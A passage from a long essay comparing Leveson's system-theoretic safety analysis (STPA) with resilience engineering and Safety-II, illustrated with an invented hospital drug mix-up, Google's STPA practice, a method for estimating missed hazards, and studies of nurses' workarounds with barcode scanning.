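Leveson accepts that designed resilience has limits, and Woods focuses mostly on what happens beyond them. Some of what he wants is still design in her broad sense, since the hospital has to decide in advance to pay for a fifth nurse. But the hospital can decide this without knowing what kind of trouble will require the extra nurse, whereas a system-safety engineer normally chooses a control to address a particular hazard.

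### Why an action made sense

When someone's action looks reckless after an accident, Dekker asks why it made sense to that person at the time, given what they knew, what they were trying to do and what else needed their attention. Any competent nurse who did not know that Mr Adams had moved might well have given Mr Brown the same drug, so disciplining the one who did would leave the ward as dangerous as before.

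Leveson shares this principle, and her process model is one way to record the answer. Dekker is more suspicious of the controls that organisations add afterwards. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020), which Dekker co-wrote, cites his earlier complaint that organisations add a control for each risk until they have built a large bureaucracy. It also cites research on "safety clutter", safety work that accumulates without making operations safer. The outpatient units with their many overlapping checklists would be an obvious place to look for it.

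### FRAM on the ward

Hollnagel set out his method for analysing everyday work, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in a 2012 book. The analyst first identifies the activities that make up the work, which Hollnagel calls functions, and describes how each can vary. The analyst then works out how variation in one function affects the others, and finally looks for ways to dampen harmful combinations of variation and encourage useful ones.

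The example below is invented, like the earlier STPA of the same ward. Each function in FRAM has six aspects. The table lists them for one function, identifying a patient during the midday medicine round.

| Aspect | Meaning | Identifying the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it works on | A dose is due for a patient |
| Output | What the function produces | A confirmed identity |
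| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The bed list is up to date |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | A scanner, a readable wristband, the nurse's attention |
| Control | What guides it | The scanning procedure |
| Time | When it must happen or how long it may take | Soon enough for the dose to be on time |

The analyst links functions by matching the output of one to a different aspect of the next. When a ward clerk updates the bed list, the output is a current record of who is in which bed, which is a precondition for identifying the patient. The patient's confirmed identity is then a precondition for giving the drug.

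Next the analyst finds out how each function varies in practice. The clerk should enter every move as soon as it happens, but visitors need her at the desk, so she enters the morning's moves together at 11.50. This does no harm when the round starts at noon, but on days when the printer is slow, the nurses start at 11.40 so that the last patients still get their medicine on time. If a wristband won't scan, they use a spare label, which is usually safe because the bed list shows who is in the bed.

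One day the printer is slow and the nurses start at 11.40. Mr Adams changed beds at 11.00, but the list still shows him in his old bed, where Mr Brown now lies. Mr Brown's wristband will not scan. A nurse checks the list, scans Mr Adams's label and gives Mr Brown a drug prescribed for Mr Adams.

Mr Brown would not have received the drug if any one of the three variations had been absent. The list would have been correct if the clerk had entered the moves promptly or the nurses had started at noon, and the software would have raised an alert if the wristband had been readable. Hollnagel calls this kind of combination functional resonance, because variations that hardly matter separately can reinforce one another. The clerk did not know that the nurses sometimes started early, and they did not know that she entered the moves at 11.50.

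The analyst would not necessarily forbid any of these habits. The nurses could tell the clerk before they start early, and she could enter the moves first. The early start is worth keeping because it gets patients their medicine on time.

An analyst using STPA could find the same accident, as a case in which late feedback leaves the nurse with a wrong model. But STPA works back from a hazard to its possible causes, whereas FRAM starts from ordinary work, so it depends on somebody having watched the clerk. FRAM also gives the analyst less help in deciding what matters. If each function can go as usual, late or imprecisely, three functions have 27 possible combinations and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Many of those functions would not affect one another, but the analyst would still have to choose which combinations to examine, and a list of hazards would be a sensible way to do that.

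### Guided adaptability

Provan and colleagues try to turn the school's ideas into a job for safety professionals. They contrast two ways of managing safety. Under centralised control, the organisation decides what is safe and presses everyone to follow the plan. Under guided adaptability, the organisation still makes a plan but expects the plan to be partly wrong, and helps people depart from it safely. They call the first approach "plan and conform" and the second "plan and revise".

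Guided adaptability calls for four capacities: anticipation, readiness to respond, proactive learning and synchronisation. The first three overlap with Hollnagel's potentials. Synchronisation means getting information across organisational boundaries in time for people to coordinate, which the clerk and the nurses had failed to do.

Readiness to respond requires spare people, equipment and time. Provan and his co-authors admit that organisations find these hard to keep, because they look like waste to anyone trying to improve efficiency. They want safety professionals to keep an inventory of resources the organisation can move to a department in trouble, and to train staff to deal with surprises. They also want managers to give up some production when safety margins are thin or uncertain. They even want a company to celebrate when it loses a contract because its bid included the cost of safety.

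Workers also need enough authority to adjust their work as conditions change, without fear of punishment. Employers who rely on centralised control often let workers stop a job that looks unsafe. Stopping is little help to a nurse whose patient needs an antibiotic now, because she needs permission to do the job differently.

Safety professionals would spend much of their time watching ordinary work, as learners rather than inspectors, and then decide which adaptations to reinforce and which to undermine. On this ward they might encourage the early start and try to get rid of the spare labels. Provan and colleagues warn that such decisions are difficult but give no clear test for making them. The natural test is whether an adaptation could lead to a hazard, and a safety professional would need something like Leveson's analysis to apply it. Provan and colleagues allow for this, since they say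 that guided adaptability builds on centralised control and include STAMP among the methods that safety professionals might use. They also describe their proposals as tentative and unlikely to reflect current practice.

### Does anyone practise Safety-I?

Provan and his co-authors treat centralised control as another name for Safety-I and say it dominates safety management. Leveson wrote in 2020 that what Hollnagel calls Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. In 2026 she claimed that Safety-I had not been the prevailing approach in any industry, including healthcare, in the past 150 years.

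She is right if Safety-I means reacting only after accidents. Hospitals, for example, sterilise instruments before anyone gets an infection. But Hollnagel's own summary of Safety-I, which she reproduces, also includes responding to risks that managers judge unacceptable. Hollnagel and colleagues say that Safety-I can begin by identifying hazards in order to eliminate or contain them. This makes it partly preventive, although Hollnagel invited the misunderstanding by labelling it "reactive".

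Hollnagel says that Safety-I explains accidents by failures and malfunctions, which investigators trace back to their causes. Leveson concedes that standard safety engineering has used much the same model, a linear chain of failure events, and she offers STAMP as the alternative. She has a stronger case when she denies that engineers see people mainly as a liability. Yet she also says that efforts to improve safety in healthcare have concentrated on individuals such as doctors and nurses, which is close to Hollnagel's complaint.

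Provan and colleagues' best evidence is a survey by Hale and Guldenmund of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries. In every country, more than 60 per cent of respondents performed tasks such as checking compliance, assessing workplace risks, writing procedures, investigating accidents and auditing behaviour. Writing and enforcing rules is evidently a large part of the job, but the respondents also assessed risks, so they did not simply wait for accidents. Many of the tasks belong to workplace safety, the field that Leveson says Hollnagel mistook for safety engineering in general. The survey therefore suggests that something like Safety-I is common in workplace safety, but it does not show that the engineers who design aircraft or medical devices practise it.

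Not every critic of Safety-II shares Leveson's doubts. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022) criticizes the "New View" of safety, which includes Safety-II, but also discusses how it might coexist with "traditional Safety-1". Hollnagel's white paper and the article on guided adaptability both appeared before Leveson's critique, so neither is a reply to it. When she repeated the charge in 2026, the only works by Hollnagel she cited were his 2014 and 2017 books, and none of these works contains an answer from him or his colleagues.

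Hollnagel has also misdescribed Leveson's approach. He and his colleagues list STAMP among the models that express the "causality credo", the belief that adverse outcomes happen because something goes wrong and that investigators can find and treat the causes. STAMP lets investigators look for causes, but Leveson built it around feedback loops because she thought a search for failed parts was inadequate. Woods and Dekker seem to have read her differently. In their article with Provan, they name her among the writers who had called for more attention to adaptability.

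## How many hazards can be found before a system is used

Both schools accept that no analyst foresees everything. They disagree about how much a good analysis misses, and so about how much of the safety work designers can finish before a system is used. Hollnagel thinks that in many modern workplaces even a good analysis misses a great deal, because the workplaces keep changing. Leveson thinks he treats designed systems as if they were natural phenomena, such as the weather.

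### Work that changes while someone describes it

In *From protection to resilience*, Hollnagel (2008) sets four conditions for calling a system tractable. People must know the principles on which the system works, its description must not need too many details, someone must be able to write that description fairly quickly, and the system must not change while they are writing it. He considers the last condition the most important. Nobody can write complete instructions for the people who work in an intractable system, because some details are missing or already out of date. His 2014 book gives an assembly line and a suburban railway as examples of tractable systems, and financial markets and emergency management after a natural disaster as examples of intractable ones.

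Hollnagel applies this argument to people and organisations, but not to machinery, whose safety he says engineers must design in detail. He concludes that precautions taken in advance can't by themselves make an intractable system acceptably safe, and that managers also have to watch how the work is going and step in when its variations start to combine badly. He calls the precautions "safety by design" and the managers' work "safety by management".

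Leveson replies that engineers could not build cars and aircraft if nobody understood how they work, and that these machines do not change faster than engineers can describe them. She therefore thinks intractability applies only to natural or non-engineered systems, and she rejects Hollnagel's examples. Governments nearly always design emergency management in advance, since otherwise the supplies, radios and trained workers would not be there when a disaster struck. Financial markets also have designed controls, including procedures that halt trading during a panic.

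Leveson claims that people can "usually" predict the emergent behaviour of engineered systems, but she gives no figures for how often such predictions succeed. She also writes that systems theory, the basis of her method, suits systems where people know the basic design and control changes to it. Aircraft manufacturers control changes to their aircraft, but on the ward with the unreliable wristbands, nobody in charge had approved the clipboard of spare labels or knew that the clerk entered the morning's bed moves at 11.50.

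A detailed description of that ward could be wrong within a week, as patients move and printers break, but the hazard of a patient receiving a drug prescribed for someone else would not change. Hollnagel's argument therefore casts more doubt on the analyst's list of causes than on the list of hazards. Leveson expects causes to change and wants organisations to analyse planned changes before making them and to have procedures for noticing unplanned ones. This is sensible, but it means part of the analysis has to continue for as long as the ward is open, which Hollnagel would call safety by management.

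### Whether operators can understand what designers could not

Leveson also turns Hollnagel's argument against him. She writes that the last thing she wants is to ask a human to operate a dangerous system that is so hard to understand. If the engineers who designed it and had time to study it can't understand it, an operator has little chance of reacting correctly in real time when something unexpected happens. Resilience engineers can't answer this just by saying that people adapt, because an operator who misunderstands the situation may adapt in a way that makes it worse.

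Resilience engineers could answer that the operator has an easier problem than the designer. Suppose ten things on a ward, such as the printer, the bed list and the number of nurses, can each be normal or abnormal. That makes 1,024 possible combinations, and a designer specifying safe work in advance would have to consider every one that mattered. A nurse at a bedside has to deal with only the one that has occurred, and she doesn't need to understand the whole hospital to give the patient the right drug. She also has information the designer lacked, because she can see the patient and ask him his name.

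This answer works if the operator can see the relevant facts, has time to think about them and has some way to act. The pilots at Warsaw knew they were on the ground, but their aircraft's software controlled the reverse thrust and had not detected the landing. The nurse who gave Mr Brown the wrong drug could have asked his name, but the bed list gave her no reason to doubt who he was. Asking would not have helped if he had been unconscious.

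Operators of a nuclear plant or a large software service can see almost none of the system directly, so they rely on instruments that the designers chose. If the designers did not foresee a situation, they may not have provided an instrument that would reveal it. Leveson's argument is much stronger for these systems than for a hospital ward, where staff can look at the patient.

Leveson's usual remedy is to give operators information and a means of intervening, which does not require designers to foresee every situation. She criticises designers who leave this out because they are sure their system can correct itself, and a resilience engineer would agree with her. She adds that some losses will happen whatever designers and operators do, and that people should remember this when deciding whether to build an extremely dangerous system. How often operators will need to improvise depends on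 how many hazards the analysts miss.

### Comparisons with older methods

Engineers have mostly compared STPA with two older methods. In fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, analysts start from an unwanted event and identify the combinations of smaller events that could produce it. In failure modes and effects analysis, they start from the parts, identify how each could fail, and trace the effects on the system.

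Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared all three in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015). They randomly assigned 21 students at the University of Stuttgart to three groups of seven. The students analysed the software that controls train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. With STPA, the students identified more different software safety requirements than with the other methods, but took longer. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found no significant difference in how easy the methods were to use or understand.

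Neither researcher worked at MIT, so the result gives STPA some independent support. But the participants were students, and experienced engineers might get different results. Some of STPA's advantage may also have come from the extra time the students spent on it. Counting requirements gives a trivial one the same weight as one that prevents a collision, and the count can't show how many requirements the students missed with all three methods.

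Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe an earlier study in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and compared the results with those of the aviation industry's recommended process. With STPA they identified hazards that the recommended process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. This fits Leveson's claim that the older methods are weak in those areas, but she was testing her own method.

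The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, had reason to compare methods because engineers at its member companies had complained that traditional failure analysis was less effective than they wanted for digital controls. Ray Torok, an EPRI project manager, explained this to advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at a meeting transcribed in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013). He said that a bottom-up analysis that examines every component may run to 1,000 pages, much of it about failures that don't affect safety. He guessed that starting from the unwanted events could cut this to perhaps 100 pages and make the analysis more effective.

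One of EPRI's tests used a nuclear plant's high-pressure coolant injection system, which supplies water to the reactor in an emergency. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides about STPA, describes the test as a blind study of which methods could identify "the accident". This is a better design than counting requirements, because the analysts' results can be checked against a known answer they have not seen. But the test covers only one accident, and a method that identifies it could still miss many others.

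According to a later NRC record, EPRI compared six methods, including STPA, and concluded that none was sufficient alone, so engineers would have to combine several. The evaluation of STPA was not wholly independent, because John Thomas, who helped develop the method, was on the EPRI team that met the NRC's advisers in 2013. But he had no obvious reason to understate what STPA could do, which makes the conclusion about its limits more credible. Engineers have since combined STPA with fault trees in a single method for digital systems in nuclear plants.

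STPA did better in a case study of the refuelling pool's backup cooling system at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. Using STPA alone, the analysts could identify every hazard scenario that earlier work had found with several methods. This is good evidence that STPA can replace some older analyses, although the earlier list may have been incomplete.

The NRC later sponsored a study of whether its own staff could use STPA. In *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, Thomas (2021) reports on seminars and workshops that 59 staff members attended. Participants found real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Thomas was again evaluating a method he had helped to develop, and the workshops were for teaching, so they were not a controlled comparison.

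### Google's use of STPA

Google has used STPA on a larger scale. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that the company's training programme began in 2021, when 40 employees took the first class. Site reliability engineers, who keep Google's services running, do most of the work. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025) write in *STPA for Software Systems* that Barroso has analysed dozens of critical internal systems with STPA and CAST over five years.

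Google's software is a good test of the dispute about intractability because people designed all of it, yet it seems to meet Hollnagel's definition. Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss of Google write, in an article for the computing association USENIX, that diagrams of how data moves through the company's systems become too complex to analyse and are almost always incomplete or out of date. Leveson therefore seems to be wrong that only natural and non-engineered systems are intractable.

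But the engineers found a simpler way to describe their systems. Holthaus says that a typical STPA control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes. In a real example with only four, the engineers immediately noticed that one controller was not getting the information it needed to make decisions. Programmers can change thousands of lines of code without changing which parts of the system control which, so such a diagram should stay accurate longer than a full description would. Leveson's approach can therefore work on a system that would be intractable if analysts tried to describe it in full.

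Google's best-documented example is a program for adding road closures to Google Maps. Theo Klein, an engineer who led the analysis, describes it in the Google podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. The program was to read a file of current closures, compare it with the previous file and add any new ones to the map. The design looked simple and everyone had approved it. Before the developers built it, Klein asked them for an hour and a half to look for flaws.

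The analysts began with the loss they wanted to avoid, such as sending drivers across the route of a parade, and asked how a closure could be missing from the map. Suppose the program reads a file that lists the parade but fails to update the map. The next file also lists the parade, so the program finds no difference between the two files and never retries the update. The designers had assumed that the map always matched the previous file.

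The developers found three flaws in that first session and asked for another. They eventually found seven, in about 27 hours of work shared among five engineers. This included the time to fix them, which only meant rewriting a design document. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) gives the total as 26 hours and estimates that finding the flaws later would have meant weeks or months of work. The analysis took so little time partly because Klein already knew the method. Holthaus reports that it is hard to learn, and that most people who attended Google's workshops did not go on to try it on their own systems.

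Klein estimates that the engineers analysed only 20 per cent of the control structure. If the rest contained flaws at the same rate, there would be 28 more. The true number may be lower, since engineers have reason to start with the parts that worry them most. Klein says Google rarely completes an STPA, usually because engineers find so much in the first fifth. His colleague Jeffrey Snover says that engineers using MIT's version are expected to solve every problem, which suits a nuclear plant or an aircraft carrier but not commercial software. Google instead prioritises scenarios that can arise in many ways and are cheap to prevent. That may be a reasonable business decision, but it means Google's engineers often know they have left part of a system unexamined.

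Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that engineers have found hundreds of scenarios in some of Google's most complex systems, and that each analysis takes weeks of an engineer's time. Thomas and colleagues say that engineers using STPA have several times identified a critical flaw weeks before it caused a major outage. Such cases would be better evidence than a count of scenarios, because the outage confirms that the flaw was real, but the slides do not describe the cases or give the number of outages that no analysis had predicted. All of Google's figures come from people who work for the company or helped to develop STPA, and no outsider has published a check of them.

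### Why a long list may still be incomplete

Engineers learn something useful by finding hundreds of scenarios, but they can't tell from the number how many remain. The number could be high because the analysis was thorough or because the system has many flaws. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) acknowledges that it is difficult to assess whether any method finds all the causes of a hazard. It suggests comparing the causes analysts identified with the hazards people report over the system's lifetime.

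Such a comparison could take decades, and its results would be hard to interpret. If engineers fix the flaws they find, the scenarios they predicted should not happen. Most of the problems that do occur will then be ones they missed, which could make a good analysis look like a failure. Researchers would have to keep the original list of predicted scenarios and count the serious problems that were not on it, while allowing for changes to the system since the analysis.

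Biologists have a quicker way to estimate how many animals they have not seen. They mark and release some fish from a lake, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked. Engineers could similarly estimate how many hazards they have missed by having two teams of analysts search separately and checking how many of the second team's hazards the first team also found.

Suppose two teams analyse the same ward without talking to each other. Team A finds 40 scenarios and Team B finds 30, of which 20 are the same. Team B has found half of Team A's scenarios. If Team B is equally good at finding the others, its 30 are half of all the scenarios, so there are about 60 in total. The calculation is:

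estimated total = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

Between them the teams have found 50 different scenarios (40 + 30 − 20), so they have probably missed about 10.

The estimate depends heavily on how many scenarios the teams have in common, and deciding which scenarios count as the same is partly a matter of judgement. Team A might write "the nurse scans the wrong label" where Team B has separate scenarios for an old label, a neighbour's label and a misprinted one. The table shows how the estimate would change with the number of shared scenarios.

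| Scenarios in common | Found by at least one team | Estimated total | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 45 | 48 | 3 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 15 | 55 | 80 | 25 |

The calculation also assumes that Team B is equally likely to find a scenario whether or not Team A found it. This is doubtful if the same instructor trained both teams or the same manager briefed them, because they will tend to look in the same places and find more of the same scenarios. The estimate will then be too low. If one team consists of nurses and the other of software engineers, they may find few of the same scenarios, and the estimate could be too high.

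A more serious problem for safety is that some scenarios are hard for anyone to imagine. Suppose the ward has 100 scenarios, including 40 that would not occur to either team. Of the other 60, one team could still find 40 and the other 30, with 20 found by both. They would estimate that they had missed 10 scenarios when they had missed 50. A third team with the same blind spots would not help much. The scenarios that resilience engineers worry about most are likely to be the ones that are hard to imagine, so a reassuring estimate would not answer their concern.

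NRC staff raised related concerns after their STPA workshops, in the part they wrote of Thomas's report about next steps. They considered what they would do if a company argued that its reactor controls were safe because STPA had identified all the significant hazards. They observed that the analysis would depend on the competence of the people who did it, and that the NRC had no criteria for judging that competence. The staff also did not yet understand what makes one STPA better than another. They thought STPA would be a useful addition to the NRC's existing reviews, but they needed experience on a real project before they could evaluate a safety case that relied on it.

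### Controlling a hazard without knowing every cause

An incomplete list of causes is less worrying if a control works whatever the cause. Torok told the NRC's advisers that faulty software can be perfectly safe for a plant if the wider design keeps the faults from doing harm. The committee's chairman, Charles Brown, agreed. He had never seen software delivered without errors, however much testing it had undergone, yet the systems had worked satisfactorily.

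On the ward, a nurse who asks patients to state their names before every dose could catch a mix-up between patients, whether it came from an old label, a late bed list or a cause nobody has thought of. The hospital would need to know about the hazard but not about every cause. This strengthens Leveson's case considerably, because a short list of hazards is much easier to complete than a list of causes. The check would still fail with patients who can't answer.

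Google had a control of this general kind before a 2021 outage that Falzone and Treynor Sloss use to explain STPA. A program monitored how much computing capacity each internal service used, and automatically reduced the allowance of any service that consistently used less than it had. The figure it received for one critical service was far too low, so it calculated a new allowance well below what the service needed. Google's engineers had anticipated that an allowance might be wrong for some reason, so they built in a delay of several weeks to let somebody intervene.

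Nobody intervened because the system gave no warning of the reduction. When the weeks of delay had passed, the program cut the allowance and caused a significant outage. The engineers would have had ample time to correct the error if they had been warned that the allowance was about to fall below what the service was using. The designers could have provided that warning without predicting the faulty figure.

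## Workarounds, and whether they cause harm

Analysts who study a system before anyone uses it will miss some of the obstacles its users meet. Many come to light later, when users work around them, as the nurses did with their clipboard of spare labels. Both schools think managers should take workarounds seriously, but they disagree about what managers should do next.

### Two readings of the clipboard

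Leveson thinks adverse events can help people find false assumptions about how a system operates. If a hospital introduces a procedure to prevent errors and staff repeatedly make errors following it, she concludes that the designers misjudged how people typically behave. The clipboard similarly suggests that the designers of the scanning procedure assumed wristbands would scan, or that nurses would have time to replace those that didn't. Neither is true on this ward.

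She also describes organisations that reward employees for following procedures rigorously. Employees who can't see a procedure's benefit and find that it slows them down may obey its letter but not its purpose. Scanning a spare label fits this description.

For resilience engineers, a workaround is the part of everyday adaptation that outsiders can see most easily, because it breaks a rule. They treat it as a source of knowledge about how the work gets done. Hollnagel told PSNet about nurses in Australia who were supposed to take equipment and computers everywhere on trolleys, but found workarounds because they could not take the trolleys into rooms with patients in sterile conditions. He wants managers to study how nurses develop such workarounds and then make the work easier. He says that insisting on the trolley would not help, and that regulations sometimes contradict one another.

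The two readings are nearly the same up to this point, and Hollnagel's remedy is a redesign. But a system-safety engineer wants the redesign to remove the need for the workaround, while a resilience engineer also wants it to leave nurses some freedom to deal with the next obstacle.

The difference matters when the hospital decides how strictly to enforce scanning. Software that refused to record any drug without a bedside scan might stop nurses from using the clipboard, but it would also obstruct a nurse whose patient was under sterile drapes with his wristband out of reach. To choose sensibly, the hospital would need to know how much harm workarounds cause and how much they prevent. Barcode scanning is a good case to study because researchers have observed nurses using it for more than twenty years.

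### What nurses do with the scanners

Cook worked on one of the earliest studies, *Improving patient safety by identifying side effects from introducing bar coding in medication administration* (Patterson, Cook and Render, 2002). The researchers watched nurses give medicines in hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, for 21 hours at one hospital before it introduced scanning and for 60 hours at three hospitals afterwards.

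Patterson and her co-authors identified five side effects. The software automatically removed some drugs from the nurses' lists, which confused the nurses. Coordination between nurses and doctors got worse. Nurses dropped some activities when they were busy, and when their goals conflicted they gave priority to whatever the computer monitored. They also found it harder to depart from the routine order of work. Patterson and her co-authors thought these might lead to new kinds of harm, although they did not measure whether errors had increased. They recommended changes to the software, hospital policies and training, so here one of the best-known resilience engineers responded to workarounds much as Leveson would.

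Koppel and colleagues collected much more detail at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, attended meetings and analysed the scanning systems' records. They found 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. The table shows four of the workarounds.

| Obstacle | What nurses did | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| A wristband was torn, soaked or chewed | Scanned a copy of the patient's barcode kept somewhere else | Confirmation of who was in the bed |
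| The computer cart did not fit into the room | Left it in the corridor and took only the scanner to the patient | The nurse could not see a warning on the screen |
| One dose came in several packages | Scanned the same package several times | A wrong drug or strength in another package went unnoticed |
| The alarm might disturb patients | Turned off the sound | The nurse could not hear a warning |

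Nurses kept the copied barcodes on doorjambs, belt rings and their sleeves. Some obstacles came from efforts to make scanning work. For example, hospitals stuck labels on medicines to remind staff to scan them, and the labels sometimes covered the barcode. Koppel and colleagues found no malice behind any of the workarounds. They doubted that repeating the rules or adding new ones would help, and wrote that following a policy should almost always be easier than working around it.

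The hospitals' scanning systems let a nurse override the check by recording a drug as given without a matching scan and stating why. In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the check for 10.3 per cent of medications and 4.2 per cent of patient identifications. About 60 per cent of the patient identification overrides involved a missing or unreadable wristband. Nobody can tell from these records how often nurses scanned a copied barcode.

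Koppel's study also offers some evidence on whether analysts can anticipate workarounds. One of the hospitals had done a failure modes and effects analysis with a team that included pharmacists, engineers and six nurses. This analysis was a source for 13 of the 15 types of workaround. The researchers learned of the other two only by watching or interviewing staff. One was leaving the cart in the corridor, and the other was sticking the barcodes from several packages on a sleeve or cart to scan them together. This supports Leveson's view that specialists can find most such problems if they work with nurses. But the nurses on the team already used the scanners, so they could describe their own workarounds instead of having to predict them.

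The same obstacles were still common many years later. In *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021), a Patient Safety Solutions newsletter, the writer recalls the first nurse he watched using a new barcode system. The label on the drug had smudged, so the nurse copied another one from the hospital's ordering software, which defeated the check. The newsletter cites a recent observational study as evidence that scanning problems remain rampant. Nurses in *I know I shouldn't but …*, a study from 2025, left the computer in the corridor, memorised the drugs they had to give, or used bed numbers to identify patients. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review from the same year, lists barriers including a shortage of working barcodes on drugs and wristbands, inflexible systems and poor maintenance.

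These findings favour Leveson on one point. Koppel and colleagues described chewed wristbands in 2008, so the problem was no surprise in 2025. Hospitals that still depend on nurses to work around it have left a known problem in place, rather than coping with the limits of foresight. Cook would reply that a hospital always has many small flaws and cannot remove them all. That is a reasonable defence for most of the 31 causes, but not for the one behind 60 per cent of the patient overrides.

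### Errors before and after scanning

Bar-code scanning seems to prevent medication errors even though nurses often work around it. *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration* (Poon and colleagues, 2010) provides the best-known evidence. Observers at an American teaching hospital watched nurses give 14,041 doses on units with and without scanning. Nurses made errors other than mistiming in 11.5 per cent of doses on units without scanning and 6.8 per cent on units with it, a reduction of about 41 per cent. Errors of this kind that could have harmed the patient fell from 3.1 to 1.6 per cent.

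The hospital did not assign units to scanning at random, and it introduced an electronic medication record along with the scanners, so the barcodes may not account for all of the benefit. But the comparison measures scanning as nurses actually used it, including any workarounds. Any errors those workarounds added did not cancel the benefit.

Other studies have had mixed results. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008) cites reductions in errors of 65 to 86 per cent, but also describes errors at hospitals with scanners, some of them after staff had used workarounds or overridden alerts. *Information technology and medication safety* (Van der Veen, 2018) discusses a review in which three studies found significantly fewer errors after hospitals introduced scanning and one found significantly more. Most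 of the errors in that one study were wrong doses and wrong times, and its explanations included poor training and workarounds.

Data from Koppel and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often a nurse who skips the check would miss a useful warning. Over one year at four hospitals, 23,828 alerts about a mismatched drug or patient apparently led staff to change what they were doing, which is nearly four for every 1,000 times that staff gave a drug or identified a patient. If the nurses on a ward bypassed 100 checks a week, and those doses were no riskier than the rest, they would miss a useful warning about once every two and a half weeks, and the workaround would seem harmless on most of the days in between.

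### Why an association is not enough

Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) directly tested the link between workarounds and errors in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*. Observers in four Dutch hospitals watched nurses give 5,793 doses to 1,230 patients, without telling the nurses exactly what they were looking for. The nurses used workarounds for 66 per cent of the doses. A later paper on the same data, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, gives 62.7 per cent. Both rates are far higher than the override rates in Koppel's study, partly because observers can see workarounds that leave no record.

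Errors were much more common when nurses used a workaround. The odds ratio was 3.06 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78), so chance is a very unlikely explanation. An odds ratio compares odds, not percentages. For example, if 5 per cent of doses went wrong without a workaround, about 14 per cent would go wrong with one.

The odds of an error could be three times as high with workarounds even if workarounds caused no errors, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose nurses give 1,000 doses, of which 200 are hard to scan and 800 are easy. The hard ones might be half-tablets in odd packaging, or drugs for agitated patients. They are also harder to give correctly, so 10 per cent of them go wrong, compared with 2 per cent of the easy ones, and both rates are the same whether or not the nurse scans the dose properly. Nurses use a workaround for 80 per cent of the hard doses and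 10 per cent of the easy ones. The table shows the average number of errors to expect, which need not be a whole number.

| Kind of dose | With a workaround | Errors | Without a workaround | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to scan | 160 | 16 (10%) | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| Easy to scan | 80 | 1.6 (2%) | 720 | 14.4 (2%) |
| All doses | 240 | 17.6 (7.3%) | 760 | 18.4 (2.4%) |

Overall, errors are about three times as common among doses with a workaround. But the error rate is 10 per cent for hard doses and 2 per cent for easy ones, with or without a workaround. The workarounds happened mostly on hard doses, which were more likely to go wrong anyway, so banning workarounds would not have prevented any errors.

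Researchers can correct for this by comparing doses that are alike in other respects. Van der Veen and colleagues adjusted their odds ratio for other factors, which makes their study stronger than the illustration. But researchers can adjust only for what the observers recorded, and it would be difficult to record everything that makes a dose awkward to give.

The timing of the workarounds suggests that this problem is real. Nurses in the Dutch hospitals were much more likely to use workarounds on the round between 6 p.m. and 10 p.m. than in the morning (odds ratio 3.60). A PSNet summary also lists the number of patients per nurse, the type of drug and the way nurses gave it as risk factors. Tired or overstretched nurses might well skip more scans and make more mistakes for other reasons.

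The types of error raise further doubt. Of the errors the Dutch observers recorded, 78 per cent were omissions, where the patient did not get a prescribed drug. Only 8 per cent involved a drug nobody had ordered, and 6 per cent a wrong dose. A scan mainly checks a drug the nurse is about to give, so it is not obvious how skipping the scan would lead her to omit the drug. A nurse who ignores the computer might overlook a dose on its list, but the drug being unavailable could also explain both the omission and the irregular scan.

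The bias could also run the other way. An experienced nurse might skip the scan mainly for patients she has known for weeks, when a mistake is unlikely. The comparison would then make workarounds look safer than they are. A better test would be to give randomly chosen wards a quick, safe alternative for patients whose wristbands won't scan, and compare their wrong-patient errors and late doses with those on the other wards. Harm would still be harder to measure than errors because it is less common. Van der Veen cites British research in which between 0.6 and 21 per cent of the medication errors that reached patients harmed them.

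Spare labels can still be dangerous. Even without statistics, it is clear how one could lead a nurse to give Mr Brown a drug meant for Mr Adams. But the Dutch study combined copied barcodes with missing wristbands, repeated scans and ignored alerts, so its average doesn't show which of them a hospital should worry about.

### Problems that nurses solve and nobody hears about

A workaround can also do harm by keeping an obstacle in place. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours. The nurses constantly met small problems, such as missing supplies or information, and were good at overcoming them. They usually did what was necessary to continue caring for the patient and then moved on, which Tucker and Edmondson call first-order problem solving. Second-order problem solving, in which the nurse also tells somebody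 who can remove the cause or tries to remove it herself, was much less common.

The nurses had good reasons for working around problems instead of reporting them. Hospitals encouraged them to take personal responsibility for solving problems without troubling busy colleagues or managers. Reporting a missing item would have left a nurse less time for her patients and might have made her seem unable to cope. But when a nurse solved a problem without reporting it, the next nurse faced the same problem.

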